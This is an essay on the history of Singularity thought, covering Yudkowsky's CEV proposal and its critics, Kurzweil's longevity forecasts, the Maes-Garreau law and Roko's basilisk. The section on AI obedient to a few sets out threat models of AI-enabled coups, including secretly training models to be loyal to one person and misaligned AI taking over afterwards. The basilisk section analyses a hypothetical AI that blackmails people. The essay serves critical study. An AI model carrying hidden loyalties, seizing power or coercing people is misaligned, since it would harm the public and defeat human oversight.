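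Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's initial goals. If the first AI will serve whoever programs it, every government and company has a reason to build it first or to sabotage whoever is ahead. They have less reason to fight if it will serve everyone. He imagined a man called Dennis who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. Third parties have no reason to support Dennis, and they can't expect others to support a rule that favors them instead, so the obvious remaining rule is to count everyone.

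According to Arbital, people could agree on such a procedure while disagreeing about its result. Two scientists who disagree about the electron's mass would each refuse to let the other program his number into an AI, but they might agree to program in the rules of evidence and let the AI find the mass. The comparison is only partly helpful, because the electron has one mass, whereas two people may still want incompatible things however much they learn. The al-Qaeda programmers might accept CEV only because they expect everyone to convert. Arbital acknowledges that agreement is easier before the AI has produced an answer.

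One reader objected that equal votes are not an obvious way to prevent conflict, because they would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, the people who could build or block the AI. A rule meant only to keep the peace would give each person enough influence to have no reason to fight, so the powerful would get more. The reader is right that fairness and peace can require different rules. Yudkowsky used both to argue for equal votes, but only fairness clearly supports them.

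### What stays in a few hands

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, the philosopher Adrià Moret draws on three questions from Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophes: whose views count, how the AI will identify them, and how it will combine them. The programmers must answer these before the AI starts, because it can't consult humanity without the answers. Yudkowsky accepted this in 2004, writing that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

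He tried to keep the programmers' influence small. They could switch the AI off before its final launch, but they must not steer it. If the first result was unacceptable, he would allow them perhaps three attempts at defining the procedure. He measured the influence this gave them in bits, where one bit is the power to choose between two futures:

$$\log_2 3 \approx 1.6.$$

Choosing the best of sixteen results would take 4 bits, which Yudkowsky thought far too many. Thirty-three bits are enough to choose one person out of eight billion to rule the rest. The number of bits measures how finely the programmers can choose, but not how much is at stake in each choice.

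Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. The job would be very hard, because a judge who refused every shocking future would also refuse moral progress. He pointed out that even many abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, and he expected any really advanced civilisation to do something that would horrify us. But without a judge, nobody would catch a mistake in the procedure until it was too late.

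Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought a plan like this would almost certainly end badly. As quoted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*, he described a group unleashing an all-powerful being because they were confident in their own predictions. He called this "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory", with no experiment to test it first. A Last Judge would answer only part of this objection, because looking at the AI's prediction of the future doesn't test whether the prediction is right.

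The later version on Arbital gives a formal veto to the people who contributed to the project. It deals with the possibility that 90 per cent of humanity, even after extrapolation, would happily vote for a world in which they could own artificial people as slaves. The procedure has these steps:

1. The AI works out the CEV of everyone on Earth.
2. It works out the CEV of the contributors alone, giving more weight to those who contributed more, and uses it to approve or reject the first result.
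3. If the contributors' CEV rejects it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out those parts of people's minds that would disregard others if they had unchecked power.
4. The contributors' CEV votes again. If it rejects this result too, the AI shuts down.

The contributors could not use the vote to give themselves a better deal, and the AI would ignore any wish to vote strategically. The veto is partly meant to protect artificial people who have no vote. But it lets the people chosen to carry out the plan also judge it, and it gives more say to those who did more and none to anyone who contributed nothing.

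Real contributors might also influence the result in less formal ways. In the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why*, a reader asked what the project would do if an insider threatened to go public unless it changed the program. Another replied that a programmer who cared enough about CEV to keep the secret might also care enough to kill to prevent a mistake. Both were speaking hypothetically, but they were right to worry about how the programmers would treat each other.

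### Who has no vote

CEV counts the people alive when it runs, including small children and members of uncontacted tribes, even though they could neither help nor obstruct the project. Arbital would include them because ignoring powerless living people seems unkind, and because they will have to live in the resulting future.

The dead would have no vote, not even those who had worked on the problem, such as I. J. Good. Arbital argues that the living can always decide to include them later, and that the dead won't be there to object. The exception is people whose bodies had been frozen, who would count if medicine could revive them. Cryonics costs money and interested the Extropians far more than the general public, so a small group could gain votes after death.

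Future people would matter only as far as the living cared about them. Yudkowsky said he valued the trillions of lives or more that might follow, but he thought at least some of the key decisions rightly belonged to the people alive now. Counting future people would also be awkward, because which of them will exist depends on what the AI does.

Moret objects most strongly to leaving out animals and possible digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers). Yudkowsky argues in defence that if people ought to care about animals, they will after enough thought, and the AI will then protect animals. Moret imagines a "CEO-CEV", which extrapolates only the wishes of the head of the company that builds the AI. With enough thought the CEO might come to care about everyone, but nobody else would want to rely on that. Animals would have to rely on humans in the same way, and factory farming gives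 them less reason for confidence. Moret also fears that a civilisation that didn't care about digital minds could create them in enormous numbers and make them suffer.

Arbital acknowledges the same difficulty and gives a political answer, which is that animals do not fund the project and won't get angry at people who seem to be taking over the world. That explains why human builders need not bargain with animals, but small children can't bargain either, and CEV includes them. The stronger reply is that nobody knows what an extrapolated wasp would want. Moret's proposal would have to answer that question before it could count a wasp's wishes.

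### Whether the wishes would agree

Hibbard thought CEV improved on the 2001 design because it no longer relied on undefined terms. But in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he pointed out that a prediction of people's future wishes is a range of possible futures with different probabilities. He doubted that a single set of wishes would hold across the whole range, however powerful the AI.

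Yudkowsky proposed that the AI act only where people's wishes cohere and leave other matters for people to decide. Nearly everyone would want to avoid being turned into paperclips, but people might never agree on pizza toppings, however long they thought about it. The AI should therefore protect them from the paperclip machine and let them choose their own toppings. He also expected hateful wishes to cancel out, such as those of Israelis and Palestinians who hate one another, while the wishes of people who love everyone would reinforce each other.

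This is a good reply if humanity needs only what Yudkowsky called "emergency first aid". It is weaker when leaving a dispute unresolved helps one side. Suppose half of humanity thinks creating conscious beings for entertainment is a terrible crime and the other half thinks it is harmless. An AI that does nothing because people disagree will let the practice continue.

Hibbard also asked what would happen if the wishes did not converge and the AI shut itself down, as the paper requires in that case. Other groups could still build a superintelligence without CEV. He didn't expect the institute to build one first, because it was competing with companies like Google and with the US Department of Defense. If it did, he expected the government to seize the project.

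Even if people's wishes converge, the result may depend on the method. A reader of *CEV*, a post on the tension between coherence and extrapolation, argued that agreement gets harder the further one extrapolates, because people differ more in their ideals than in their practical choices. The reader would first find what people agree on now, then extrapolate it. That would probably produce a more cautious AI that kept more of today's shared prejudices.

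Yudkowsky allowed that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each of which approved of itself. He hoped that one would stand out as the best, but if several were acceptable he didn't much mind which humanity got, as long as it ended up in a "Nice Place to Live". The people who wrote the starting procedure could then determine everyone's future without consulting their own preferences.

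A mistake in combining the wishes could be worse. Bostrom had suggested handling moral disagreement through an imaginary parliament whose members bargain over what to do. In one version, if they fail to agree, one of them becomes dictator by lottery. In a note of 2023, Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a fatal flaw in this. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as an ordinary person's best future is good. For everyone else, the expected value of the lottery is

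$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01.$$

Hell is worse than getting nothing, so the other 99 per cent would give up everything to avoid it. The 1 per cent could therefore demand the whole future in exchange for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the lottery. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to build CEV.

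### Nobody has consented

When Yudkowsky announced the paper, he joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the whole human species was happy for him to go ahead, according to the Foresight Institute (2004), which promotes nanotechnology. To stop people wasting time, he also required members of SL4, the movement's mailing list, to donate to the Singularity Institute before they could argue about what CEV would produce. This was a strange rule for a plan that claimed to speak for everyone. Ten dollars bought 48 hours of argument, and a thousand bought a pass until the Singularity. Pointing out problems remained free, and donors got no extra weight in the AI's calculations.

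The serious objection is that predicting what people would agree to is not the same as asking them. Yudkowsky accepted this objection when one friend is deciding for another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at guessing one another's volitions and too fond of interfering for each other's good. He thought an AI needed different rules, because a genie that warned Fred that his wish would kill him and then granted it anyway would, in his view, be little better than a gun. This is a reason for the AI to refuse a fatal request, but it does not show that the AI may reshape the world for people who have not asked it for anything.

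In the 2008 discussion, Hanson told Yudkowsky that wanting to follow humanity's combined wishes was still a wish of his own, even if it was better than most, and that many people would see an attempt to build an AI that took over the world "as an act of war against them". Yudkowsky replied that someone who offers to divide a pie equally is not on the same moral level as someone who grabs it all, and that George Washington had not been a tyrant just because he wanted a democracy. A reader pointed out that Washington had also crushed the Whiskey Rebellion, in which farmers resisted his government's taxes.

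An AI that serves everyone equally is much better than one that serves only its makers, but its makers still decide that it will be built and that everyone must live with the result. A contributor to the 2004 paper's question-and-answer section worried about people who wanted to be left alone. Yudkowsky answered that humanity could start with a collective procedure and choose individual freedom later, while a procedure that began with separate individual wishes could never be undone. He also refused to put a bill of rights into the starting code, because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong. A person's rights would therefore depend on what the rest of humanity turned out to want, and the only safeguard would be a judge or programmer who could refuse to launch the AI.

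### How CEV stands today

Yudkowsky described the paper as already obsolete when he published it and said he might scrap CEV altogether in 2005, but he didn't. Arbital still presents it as the ideal goal for a superintelligence, but only if its makers can reliably align it with very complicated goals. It recommends that the first advanced AI carry out a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and that people agree beforehand to try CEV with a later one. In the 2023 note, Yudkowsky went further, writing that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to attempt, even with a long time to think.

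He and Soares still use CEV as an example. *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that proposals for using superintelligence should not encourage anyone to race for it. CEV meets this condition because the winner gets no special share. But they concede that people could argue endlessly about its principles. Others have moved on to different plans. *Time to Think About ASI Constitutions*, a forum essay about the rules that should govern a superintelligence, discusses CEV under prior attempts and their limitations.

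### An AI that obeys a few people

The leading AI companies each decide how their own models should behave, without waiting for humanity to agree. OpenAI sets this out in its Model Spec, and Anthropic in Claude's constitution. Both documents give instructions in ordinary language, and are much closer to the lists of principles that Yudkowsky warned against in 2004 than to CEV. He thought such lists made sense only to minds that already shared human feelings. Today's models have learned enough from human writing to interpret the instructions sensibly most of the time. The companies can also revise the documents when they find mistakes, which is an advantage as long as people can still retrain the models.

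This arrangement is not a CEO-CEV, because the documents tell the models to help their users and avoid harming other people. Anthropic's also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But each company still sets its own models' values, as Hibbard predicted, and a few people there approve the text and can change it.

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain how a small group could turn this control into political power. A coup today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. If AIs can do these jobs, the leader can replace people who might refuse with AIs that obey. A head of government might openly commission military AIs that obey nobody else. Someone inside a company might secretly train its models to be loyal to one person, which could go unnoticed until armies depended on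 them. Or a few executives might keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons that nobody else could match.

None of this requires an AI to misunderstand its instructions. One reader of the essay remarked that if AIs took over a country on somebody's orders and handed that person the power, alignment would appear to be working. The usual division into Friendly and unfriendly AI hides this outcome because it combines whether an AI does what its makers intend with whom they intend it to serve.

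| Outcome | Does the AI do what its makers intend? | Whom does it serve? | Who loses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | Yes | Everyone | Nobody, if it works |
| Unfriendly AI as Yudkowsky usually describes it | No | Nobody | Everyone, including its makers |
| AI obedient to a few | Yes | The people who control it | Everyone else |

By the strict definition, an AI obedient to a few people is unfriendly, since its goals are not good for humanity. But it calls for different precautions than an AI that would kill everyone. People building an AI that would kill everyone have a selfish reason to stop once they understand the danger, while people who expect to control an obedient AI have a selfish reason to continue. Research that makes AIs follow instructions more reliably lowers the risk of an AI killing everyone, but can raise the risk of an AI serving only a few. An obedient AI could also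 be dangerous long before it was superintelligent, since it would only have to be good enough to replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs.

CEV would prevent this outcome if the builders chose to use it, but like the principle of Globalism in 2000, it gives them no reason to share except their own sense of fairness. People dispute whether wealthy technologists already hope to keep the benefits, but the danger exists even if most of them don't, because a single group that controlled the most capable AIs could do it.

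Such a group might not keep its power for long. The same reader argued that people who attempt a coup with AI make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over, because they have to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily use other people to control it. They would then have removed everyone who might have helped them stop it.

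## Ray Kurzweil's forecast that people alive today could escape death

Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines and become superintelligent themselves, and he thinks many people alive now will live to do it. In his version of the Singularity, nobody has to work out whose wishes a superintelligence should serve. Kurzweil, an American inventor born in 1948, helped develop software that reads printed text and synthesisers that imitate real instruments. His 2005 book did much to popularise the Singularity outside the mailing lists where the movement began.

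### The exponential argument

Kurzweil thinks most forecasters underestimate future change because they expect it to continue at today's pace. A short piece of an exponential curve looks straight, so they extend it as a straight line. In the Q&A he published with *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated that information technology doubles in power about every year by measures such as performance per dollar. Ten doublings multiply its power by about a thousand, and thirty by about a billion.

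He also believed that the overall pace of innovation doubles every ten years. If each decade counts at the pace it ends with, the twenty-first century contains

$$10 \times (2 + 4 + 8 + \dots + 1024) = 20{,}460$$

years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. This is probably how he arrived at his own figure of about 20,000. The sum is correct, but nobody has an agreed way to measure a year of progress.

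Kurzweil estimated that a computer would need to do 10 quadrillion calculations a second to match a human brain. He expected that much computing to cost about $1,000 by 2020, and the same money to buy a thousand times as much by 2030. For the software, he relied on brain scanning. Scans were getting sharper every year, so he thought scientists would have working models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s and could copy its methods. Those models don't exist. Companies made their most capable AIs by training large networks on human writing, so human-level AI may arrive roughly when he predicted, but by a different method.

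His two main dates have hardly changed. He expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge conversing with it in writing couldn't tell it from a person. He sets the Singularity at 2045. In 2005, he predicted that the machine intelligence created in that year alone would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. According to Penguin's summary of his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, people will be able to connect their brains directly to AI by 2045 and become a million times more intelligent. Publishers Weekly's review of the book quotes his explanation that engineers would add "layers of virtual neurons" to the brain's outer layer, and these would run on distant computers.

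### Living until the treatments arrive

Kurzweil expected three overlapping revolutions to keep people alive. Biotechnology would come first, switching off harmful genes and growing young replacement cells from a patient's own skin. He cited an experiment in which researchers blocked a gene involved in storing fat, and the mice ate a lot, stayed thin and lived 20 per cent longer. Nanotechnology would then send robots the size of blood cells through the body to destroy germs, correct DNA errors and reverse ageing. The last revolution would be human-level AI, and people would eventually be able to back up the important details of their brains and run them on faster hardware.

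A person doesn't have to survive until the last revolution without help, because each treatment only has to keep them alive until the next. Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman gave an earlier book the subtitle *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. He now calls the turning point "longevity escape velocity". Suppose that a person can expect to live $L$ more years, and that medicine adds $g$ years to this for every year that passes. After $n$ years, the time they have left is

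$$L + (g - 1)n.$$

If $g$ is below 1, they still run out of time, but more slowly. Someone with eight years left would live sixteen if medicine gave back half a year every year. When $g$ reaches 1, the time left stops shrinking, and above 1 it grows. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that Kurzweil said at a 2024 festival that "diligent" people would reach this point by 2029. He gives a range of 2029 to 2035 in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, and says around 2032 in remarks collected in *Ray Kurzweil*.

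Some of his other dates have already passed.

| Forecast | Made in | Due by | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology can overcome most major diseases and greatly slow ageing | 2005 | About 2020 | Missed |
| Technology can return Kurzweil to a biological age of 40 | 2009 | 2024 | Missed |
| Cheap table-top machines can make almost any product | 2005 | The 2020s | No sign of them |
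| AI reaches human level | 2005 | 2029 | Open |
| Diligent people reach longevity escape velocity | 2024 | 2029 to 2035 | Open |
| The Singularity | 2005 | 2045 | Open |

Kurzweil's forecasts about medicine have done worse than those about AI. In 2024 he could point to language models that give intelligent answers on almost any subject, but his medical evidence was more modest. He said that the drug Repatha had helped bring his "bad" cholesterol down to 10 and that an external artificial pancreas was managing his diabetes. Treatments like these may well lengthen a life, but they control particular diseases and don't stop ageing.

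### Why disaster is not half of his picture

Kurzweil takes the risk of disaster seriously but, unlike Yudkowsky, doesn't treat it as one of only two likely outcomes. The contents page of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) lists a chapter on promise and peril, with a section on protection from "unfriendly" AI, but the front flap describes his view of the future as "radically optimistic".

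The danger Kurzweil described most fully in his questions and answers was that a terrorist could engineer a virus that was deadly, spread easily and caused no symptoms for a long time. He opposed giving up the technology, partly because a ban would drive research underground and leave responsible scientists without the tools to defend everyone else. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument about nanotechnology in 2000. Kurzweil asked Congress for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to prepare a rapid response to new viruses. He thus expected a series of dangers that people could prepare for and survive, not a single fatal mistake.

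Kurzweil also doubts that AI will be separate from humanity, with its own interests. He told Next Big Idea Club that AI is "not an alien invasion" because it is evolving from within humanity and will reflect it. In The Kurzweil Library's *Will human intelligence amplication widen the divide between ‘haves’ and ‘have nots’?*, he tells a reader that AIs are "not a race apart". If people and machines become one civilisation, there may be no separate AI that could turn against people.

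But a machine's origin doesn't determine what it will do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also had human makers. Kurzweil's dates are also a problem. In Penguin's summary, AI passes human intelligence by the end of this decade and becomes superintelligent during the 2030s, while people connect their brains to it by 2045. He expects superhuman AI to help engineers build the connection, so merging can't protect people from a superintelligence in the years before they join it. In 2005, he expected tiny robots in the brain to make most of a person's intelligence nonbiological during the 2030s, which would have shortened the gap.

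### Who would live long enough

Kurzweil doesn't ask anyone to believe in the Singularity. A person who had never heard of it could take the same drugs and live just as long. He also sets no limit on how many people can benefit. When asked about overpopulation, he replied that nanotechnology could meet the material needs of a human population of any size.

But people have to be alive when the treatments arrive. At Yudkowsky's figure of 150,000 deaths a day, about 1.5 billion people would die between 2005, when the book was published, and 2032. Kurzweil offers them no comparable way to escape death, however good their lives were.

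Kurzweil told Next Big Idea Club that once AI has solved ageing, a person's risk of dying will not rise with age. How old someone is at that point would still matter. If the risk stays at $q$ a year, the average time left is about $1/q$ years. For a young adult with a risk of 0.1 per cent, that is 1,000 years, which fits the claim in Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born. For an old person with a risk of 5 per cent, it is 20 years. To live that long, old people would need treatments that made them younger, like the ones Kurzweil had expected by 2024.

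The word "diligent" suggests that people can earn survival by looking after themselves. They can improve their chances, but someone who eats well and exercises may still get cancer at forty. Diligence also costs money if it means regular tests and new drugs.

In 2014, Joseph Ting, an Australian health researcher, feared that people who could afford enhancements would outlive and perhaps exploit those who couldn't. Kurzweil replied in Ting and Kurzweil (2014), *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity*, that the price of any information technology falls by about half every year. He wrote that only the wealthy could afford mobile phones fifteen years earlier, and that the world now had about six billion of them. He thought rich people buy a technology while it works badly, and that it is almost free by the time it works well. He gave CNNMoney the same answer and promised that tiny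 medical robots would be available to everyone, according to Afflictor's *Nanobots Will Be Available To Everyone*.

Suppose that an effective treatment costs $1 million at first, and that most people could get it at $1,000. If the price halves every year, this takes about ten years. If it falls by 10 per cent a year, it takes about 66:

$$\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 2} \approx 10, \qquad \frac{\ln 1000}{-\ln 0.9} \approx 66.$$

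Kurzweil's answer is much stronger if medicine gets cheaper as quickly as computer chips do. He expects this because he believes biology is becoming an information technology. But patients also pay for clinical trials, patents, nurses and hospitals, and none of these halves in price every year. Even a ten-year delay would matter far more than it did with mobile phones, because many old people would die before a life-extending treatment became affordable.

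Kurzweil's remark that only the rich have new technologies "at a point in time when they don't work" also fits badly with his plan for survival. An imperfect treatment that restores half a year of life expectancy every year could keep a rich patient alive until a better one is available, while a poorer patient of the same age might die waiting for the perfected version.

Ting pointed out that poor people often get a worse product as well as a later one. In 2014 an average customer in sub-Saharan Africa might have a basic phone that couldn't reach the internet, while rich customers bought the latest iPhone. Smartphones have spread widely since then, which supports Kurzweil. But one reader of Kurzweil's website worried about people without access to drinking water. That is a harder case for Kurzweil, because the technology for supplying clean water is old and still hasn't reached everyone.

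In an interview with PBS, Kurzweil said that differences in income would remain but that "the floor will be elevated", because people could live well on free, open-source information. For life extension, the floor is the cheapest treatment. If it gives back more than a year of life every year, the poor can live on too, though the rich may have better bodies. Otherwise, the poor eventually die. A government could pay for better treatment, but Kurzweil relies mostly on falling prices to make that unnecessary.

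### The rapture for nerds

Many evangelical Christians believe in the Rapture, when Jesus will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. The science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod called the Singularity "the rapture for nerds", which became the best-known joke among its critics. In Locus (2007), the novelist Cory Doctorow quoted the phrase as "the rapture of the nerds" and called it an apt description of an apocalypse that ends the human race "in rapture and joy".

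In his 2008 essay "The Consciousness Conundrum", the science journalist John Horgan repeated MacLeod's phrase and called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He understood why people longed for it, but he thought engineers and scientists should be working on problems such as poverty, nuclear weapons and climate change. The next year, according to the science writer Carl Zimmer in Scientific American, Horgan worried that smart people were falling for "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science". Zimmer went to a Singularity conference to judge for himself and met people wearing lapel pins with the letter S.

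First Things' *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*, published in 2011 on the eve of a preacher's predicted Judgement Day, compares the two beliefs. In both, a new age begins at a particular time, death is overcome, suffering ends and people receive immortal bodies. These similarities are real, but the comparison omits who is left behind. Only the faithful are taken up in the Rapture, whereas Christians, atheists and critics of the Singularity such as John Horgan could all take the same treatment in Kurzweil's forecast.

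Kurzweil answers that his forecasts rest on data. Computing power has grown exponentially for a long time, and he thinks his critics dismiss the results because they imagine progress in a straight line. His 2005 book has more than forty graphs of such trends. He admits that nobody can predict whether a particular project will succeed, but he compares technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour physicists can predict very accurately even though they can't predict the path of a single molecule.

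This is a good answer to anyone who thinks he made the dates up, and it distinguishes him from a preacher who works them out from scripture. But it supports some of his forecasts much better than others. The price of computing is an average over thousands of companies and designs, so the comparison with a gas is reasonable, but a treatment that makes old people young is much more like a single project. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, make a related distinction between "grind" and "insight". People can often predict results that need only more work and money, but not ones that need a new idea. If nobody yet knows how to reverse ageing, a graph of falling computer prices can't show when someone will find out.

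Some followers behaved like missionaries. A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 asked members to message friends or strangers on the first of every month, at 20:45 or earlier. Its sample message read, "Nanobot revolution, AI aware, technological utopia: Singularity2045." The group believed greater awareness would bring the Singularity sooner, and wanted it by 2045 at the latest. Worley, by contrast, had wanted only a few useful recruits.

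One Facebook group is very weak evidence about the thousands of people who read Kurzweil. Its instructions don't show how many members sent the messages, and political campaigns and charities also ask supporters to contact strangers on a set day. Singularity Utopia (2011), who wrote for a website with almost the same name as the group, rejected the religious label altogether. *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* argues that a car isn't a cheetah just because both are fast, and that a technological utopia isn't heaven just because both are pleasant. That reasoning is sound, but the article also promises that the Singularity will make gods redundant and end superstition, so it is easy to see why critics thought it sounded religious.

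### Do forecasters choose dates they will live to see?

Kurzweil would be about 97 in 2045. Critics suspect that people who hope to escape death predict that the necessary technology will arrive just before they expect to die. In 2007, Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine, turned this suspicion into a rule in *The Maes-Garreau Point*. Under his "Maes-Garreau law", most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them.

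Kelly named the law after Joel Garreau, a journalist, and Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. In a 1993 talk, Maes compared the year each person expected to copy their mind into a computer with the year they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. She didn't keep the data, so nobody can check this. Kelly then collected forecasts of the Singularity and found that in half of the cases the forecaster would live to see it. But he assumed that everyone would live to 100, so a fifty-year-old could have named any year in the next half-century and still fitted the law.

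Armstrong and Sotala carried out a better test, using 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 that researchers had collected for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong turned each into a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. For 55 of them, he and Sotala could also estimate when the forecaster was likely to die, and they subtracted that year from the predicted year of AI. If the law held in its strong form, most of the differences would be close to zero. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, were within five years of zero.

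An earlier version of the test, in *AI timeline predictions*, gave 6 out of 37, or 16 per cent. Sotala had kept only one prediction from each person and assumed that most people would live to 80. Neither percentage means much without knowing how many would fall near zero by chance. In the smaller set, 25 answers were within thirty years of the expected death. If those 25 had been spread evenly across that range, the number within five years would have been about

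$$25 \times \frac{11}{61} \approx 4.5.$$

The actual number was six, and with so few people the difference could easily be luck.

AI Impacts later removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, added some missing predictions, and checked the law in another way. If people expected AI at the end of their lives, older people would predict a shorter wait. If everyone also had the same life expectancy and followed the law exactly, the correlation between age and waiting time would be −1. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which contains 65 predictions, it is −0.017, so age explains about 0.03 per cent of the variation in waiting times.

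Armstrong and Sotala did make a mistake elsewhere in their paper. They reported that experts and non-experts made very similar predictions, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person had reached a prediction. Kurzweil was among those counted in both groups. The error doesn't affect the test of life expectancy, which didn't use that column.

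A more serious limitation is that the test covered only human-level AI, which would not necessarily save anyone from dying. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that forecasters should be more prone to wishful dates when predicting the Singularity or the copying of minds into computers, because these could save their own lives. Maes and Kelly had looked at those forecasts, but one set of data was lost and the other analysis relied on a generous assumption. The law therefore fails for human-level AI but remains untested for the technologies that inspired it.

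However, over a third of the 95 predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Such a date is close enough to interest people, but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it. Kurzweil has avoided this pattern with AI by keeping to 2029 as that year has approached.

Whether Kurzweil's own forecasts fit the law depends on which date is used. With a life expectancy of 80, he would die in 2028, one year before he expects human-level AI and 17 years before he expects the Singularity. His medical forecasts matter most for his survival. In 2009 he expected to be biologically forty again by 2024. In 2024 he expected escape velocity between 2029 and 2035, when he would be between 81 and 87. Someone who badly wanted to live might postpone his hopes in this way, but so might any forecaster who had been too optimistic about medicine.

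## Roko's basilisk of 2010, a forecast that punished those who did not help

Kurzweil's readers could ignore the Singularity and still benefit from it. On 23 July 2010, a writer who called himself Roko posted a different forecast on LessWrong, a community blog about rational thinking that Yudkowsky had founded. He suggested that even a benevolent superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible and hadn't done enough to help create it. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just reading about it supposedly put people in danger.

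### Whom the AI would punish

Yudkowsky deleted the post, but *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a website hostile to LessWrong, quotes its central passage. Roko thought that if the Singularity went well, the resulting AI might already have committed itself to punishing potential donors who knew that humanity might be wiped out but gave less than all their disposable income to prevent it. The threat would make donors give more, so a Friendly AI would arrive sooner and save people who would otherwise have died. Roko admitted that punishing them would be unjust, but thought that an AI concerned only with the total amount of good might do it anyway.

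Roko's forecast almost reverses the usual idea of the elect. People who had never thought about the danger would enjoy "a world of fun and plenty", while perhaps the less generous half of the donors would live in hell. Someone who gave a fifth of their income could end up worse off than someone who had never heard of the Singularity Institute. Even donors who gave everything would be no better off than people who knew nothing about the danger.

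Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI to carry out Yudkowsky's CEV proposal. He wanted to replace the proposal with a goal that would not lead the AI to threaten people who were trying to help. He was not trying to raise money. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's door, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

Roko also thought donors could satisfy the AI cheaply by buying a lottery ticket and firmly resolving to give away the winnings. According to one interpretation of quantum physics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality, so anyone who buys a ticket wins in at least one branch.

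### How a future AI could threaten anyone now

An AI can't send a message into the past. Roko relied instead on a theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky had proposed. The Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, an account from within the community, introduces it with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, and these are the amounts you would win:

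| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $10 | $0 |
| You defect | $15 | $1 |

Whatever the other player does, you win more by defecting. But suppose the other player is an exact copy of you and will make the same choice. Then you can only win $10 each or $1 each, so it seems better to cooperate. Someone who follows causal decision theory, the standard account, would still defect, because their choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. Someone who follows Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory would cooperate, because both choices come from the same reasoning.

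The players don't have to live at the same time. In the Alignment Forum's example, Alice has read the complete code of an AI called Bob, which nobody has built yet. Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money and things she hates if she doesn't. If Alice is certain that Bob will exist one day, she seems to have a reason to pay him now.

For Roko's donors to be in Alice's position, at least three things must be true:

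1. The AI can punish the person, or a simulation of the person that they care about.
2. The AI gains something by carrying out the threat, even though the donor's decision is already in the past.
3. The donor can predict what the AI will do and will give in to the threat.

The first assumption is easiest to meet if the donor is still alive when the AI arrives. If the donor has died, the AI has to reconstruct them, and RationalWiki objects that most of the necessary information would no longer exist. The donor must also care what happens to the reconstruction. Yudkowsky holds that an exact copy of a person *is* that person, and in RationalWiki's view many of the readers who were badly frightened agreed with him. RationalWiki goes too far in calling the threat meaningless to everyone else, since a person might still want to prevent the torture of a stranger who shared their memories.

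### Why the threat fails

Suppose that early help is worth $B$ to the AI and that punishing people costs it $c$. Let $d$ be the amount by which the AI's real willingness to punish raises the chance that people help. A policy of punishment is worthwhile only if

$$dB > c.$$

The most obvious objection is that once the AI exists, it can't change what anybody gave in 2010. Punishing people would use up resources and gain it nothing, so an AI that followed causal decision theory wouldn't do it. Yudkowsky admitted that this objection is weaker against an AI that follows a decision theory like his own. Such an AI might keep a commitment even at a loss, because people had been able to predict that it would.

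However, the donors would need to predict very accurately whether the AI would punish them. The AI would benefit if they believed the threat, but punishing them would use up resources. Alice can check whether Bob is bluffing because she has his code. Real donors have only their own guesses about an AI that nobody has designed, and those guesses will be the same whether or not it eventually punishes anyone, so $d$ is zero. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried.

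A person can also make $d$ zero by refusing to give in to threats. An AI that predicts people well will foresee the refusal and have no reason to make the threat. If it predicts people badly, it probably can't copy them faithfully either. According to the Alignment Forum, nobody has formally proved that an ideal reasoner would ignore all blackmail of this kind. But a donor doesn't need that proof, because they still lack Alice's knowledge of the code.

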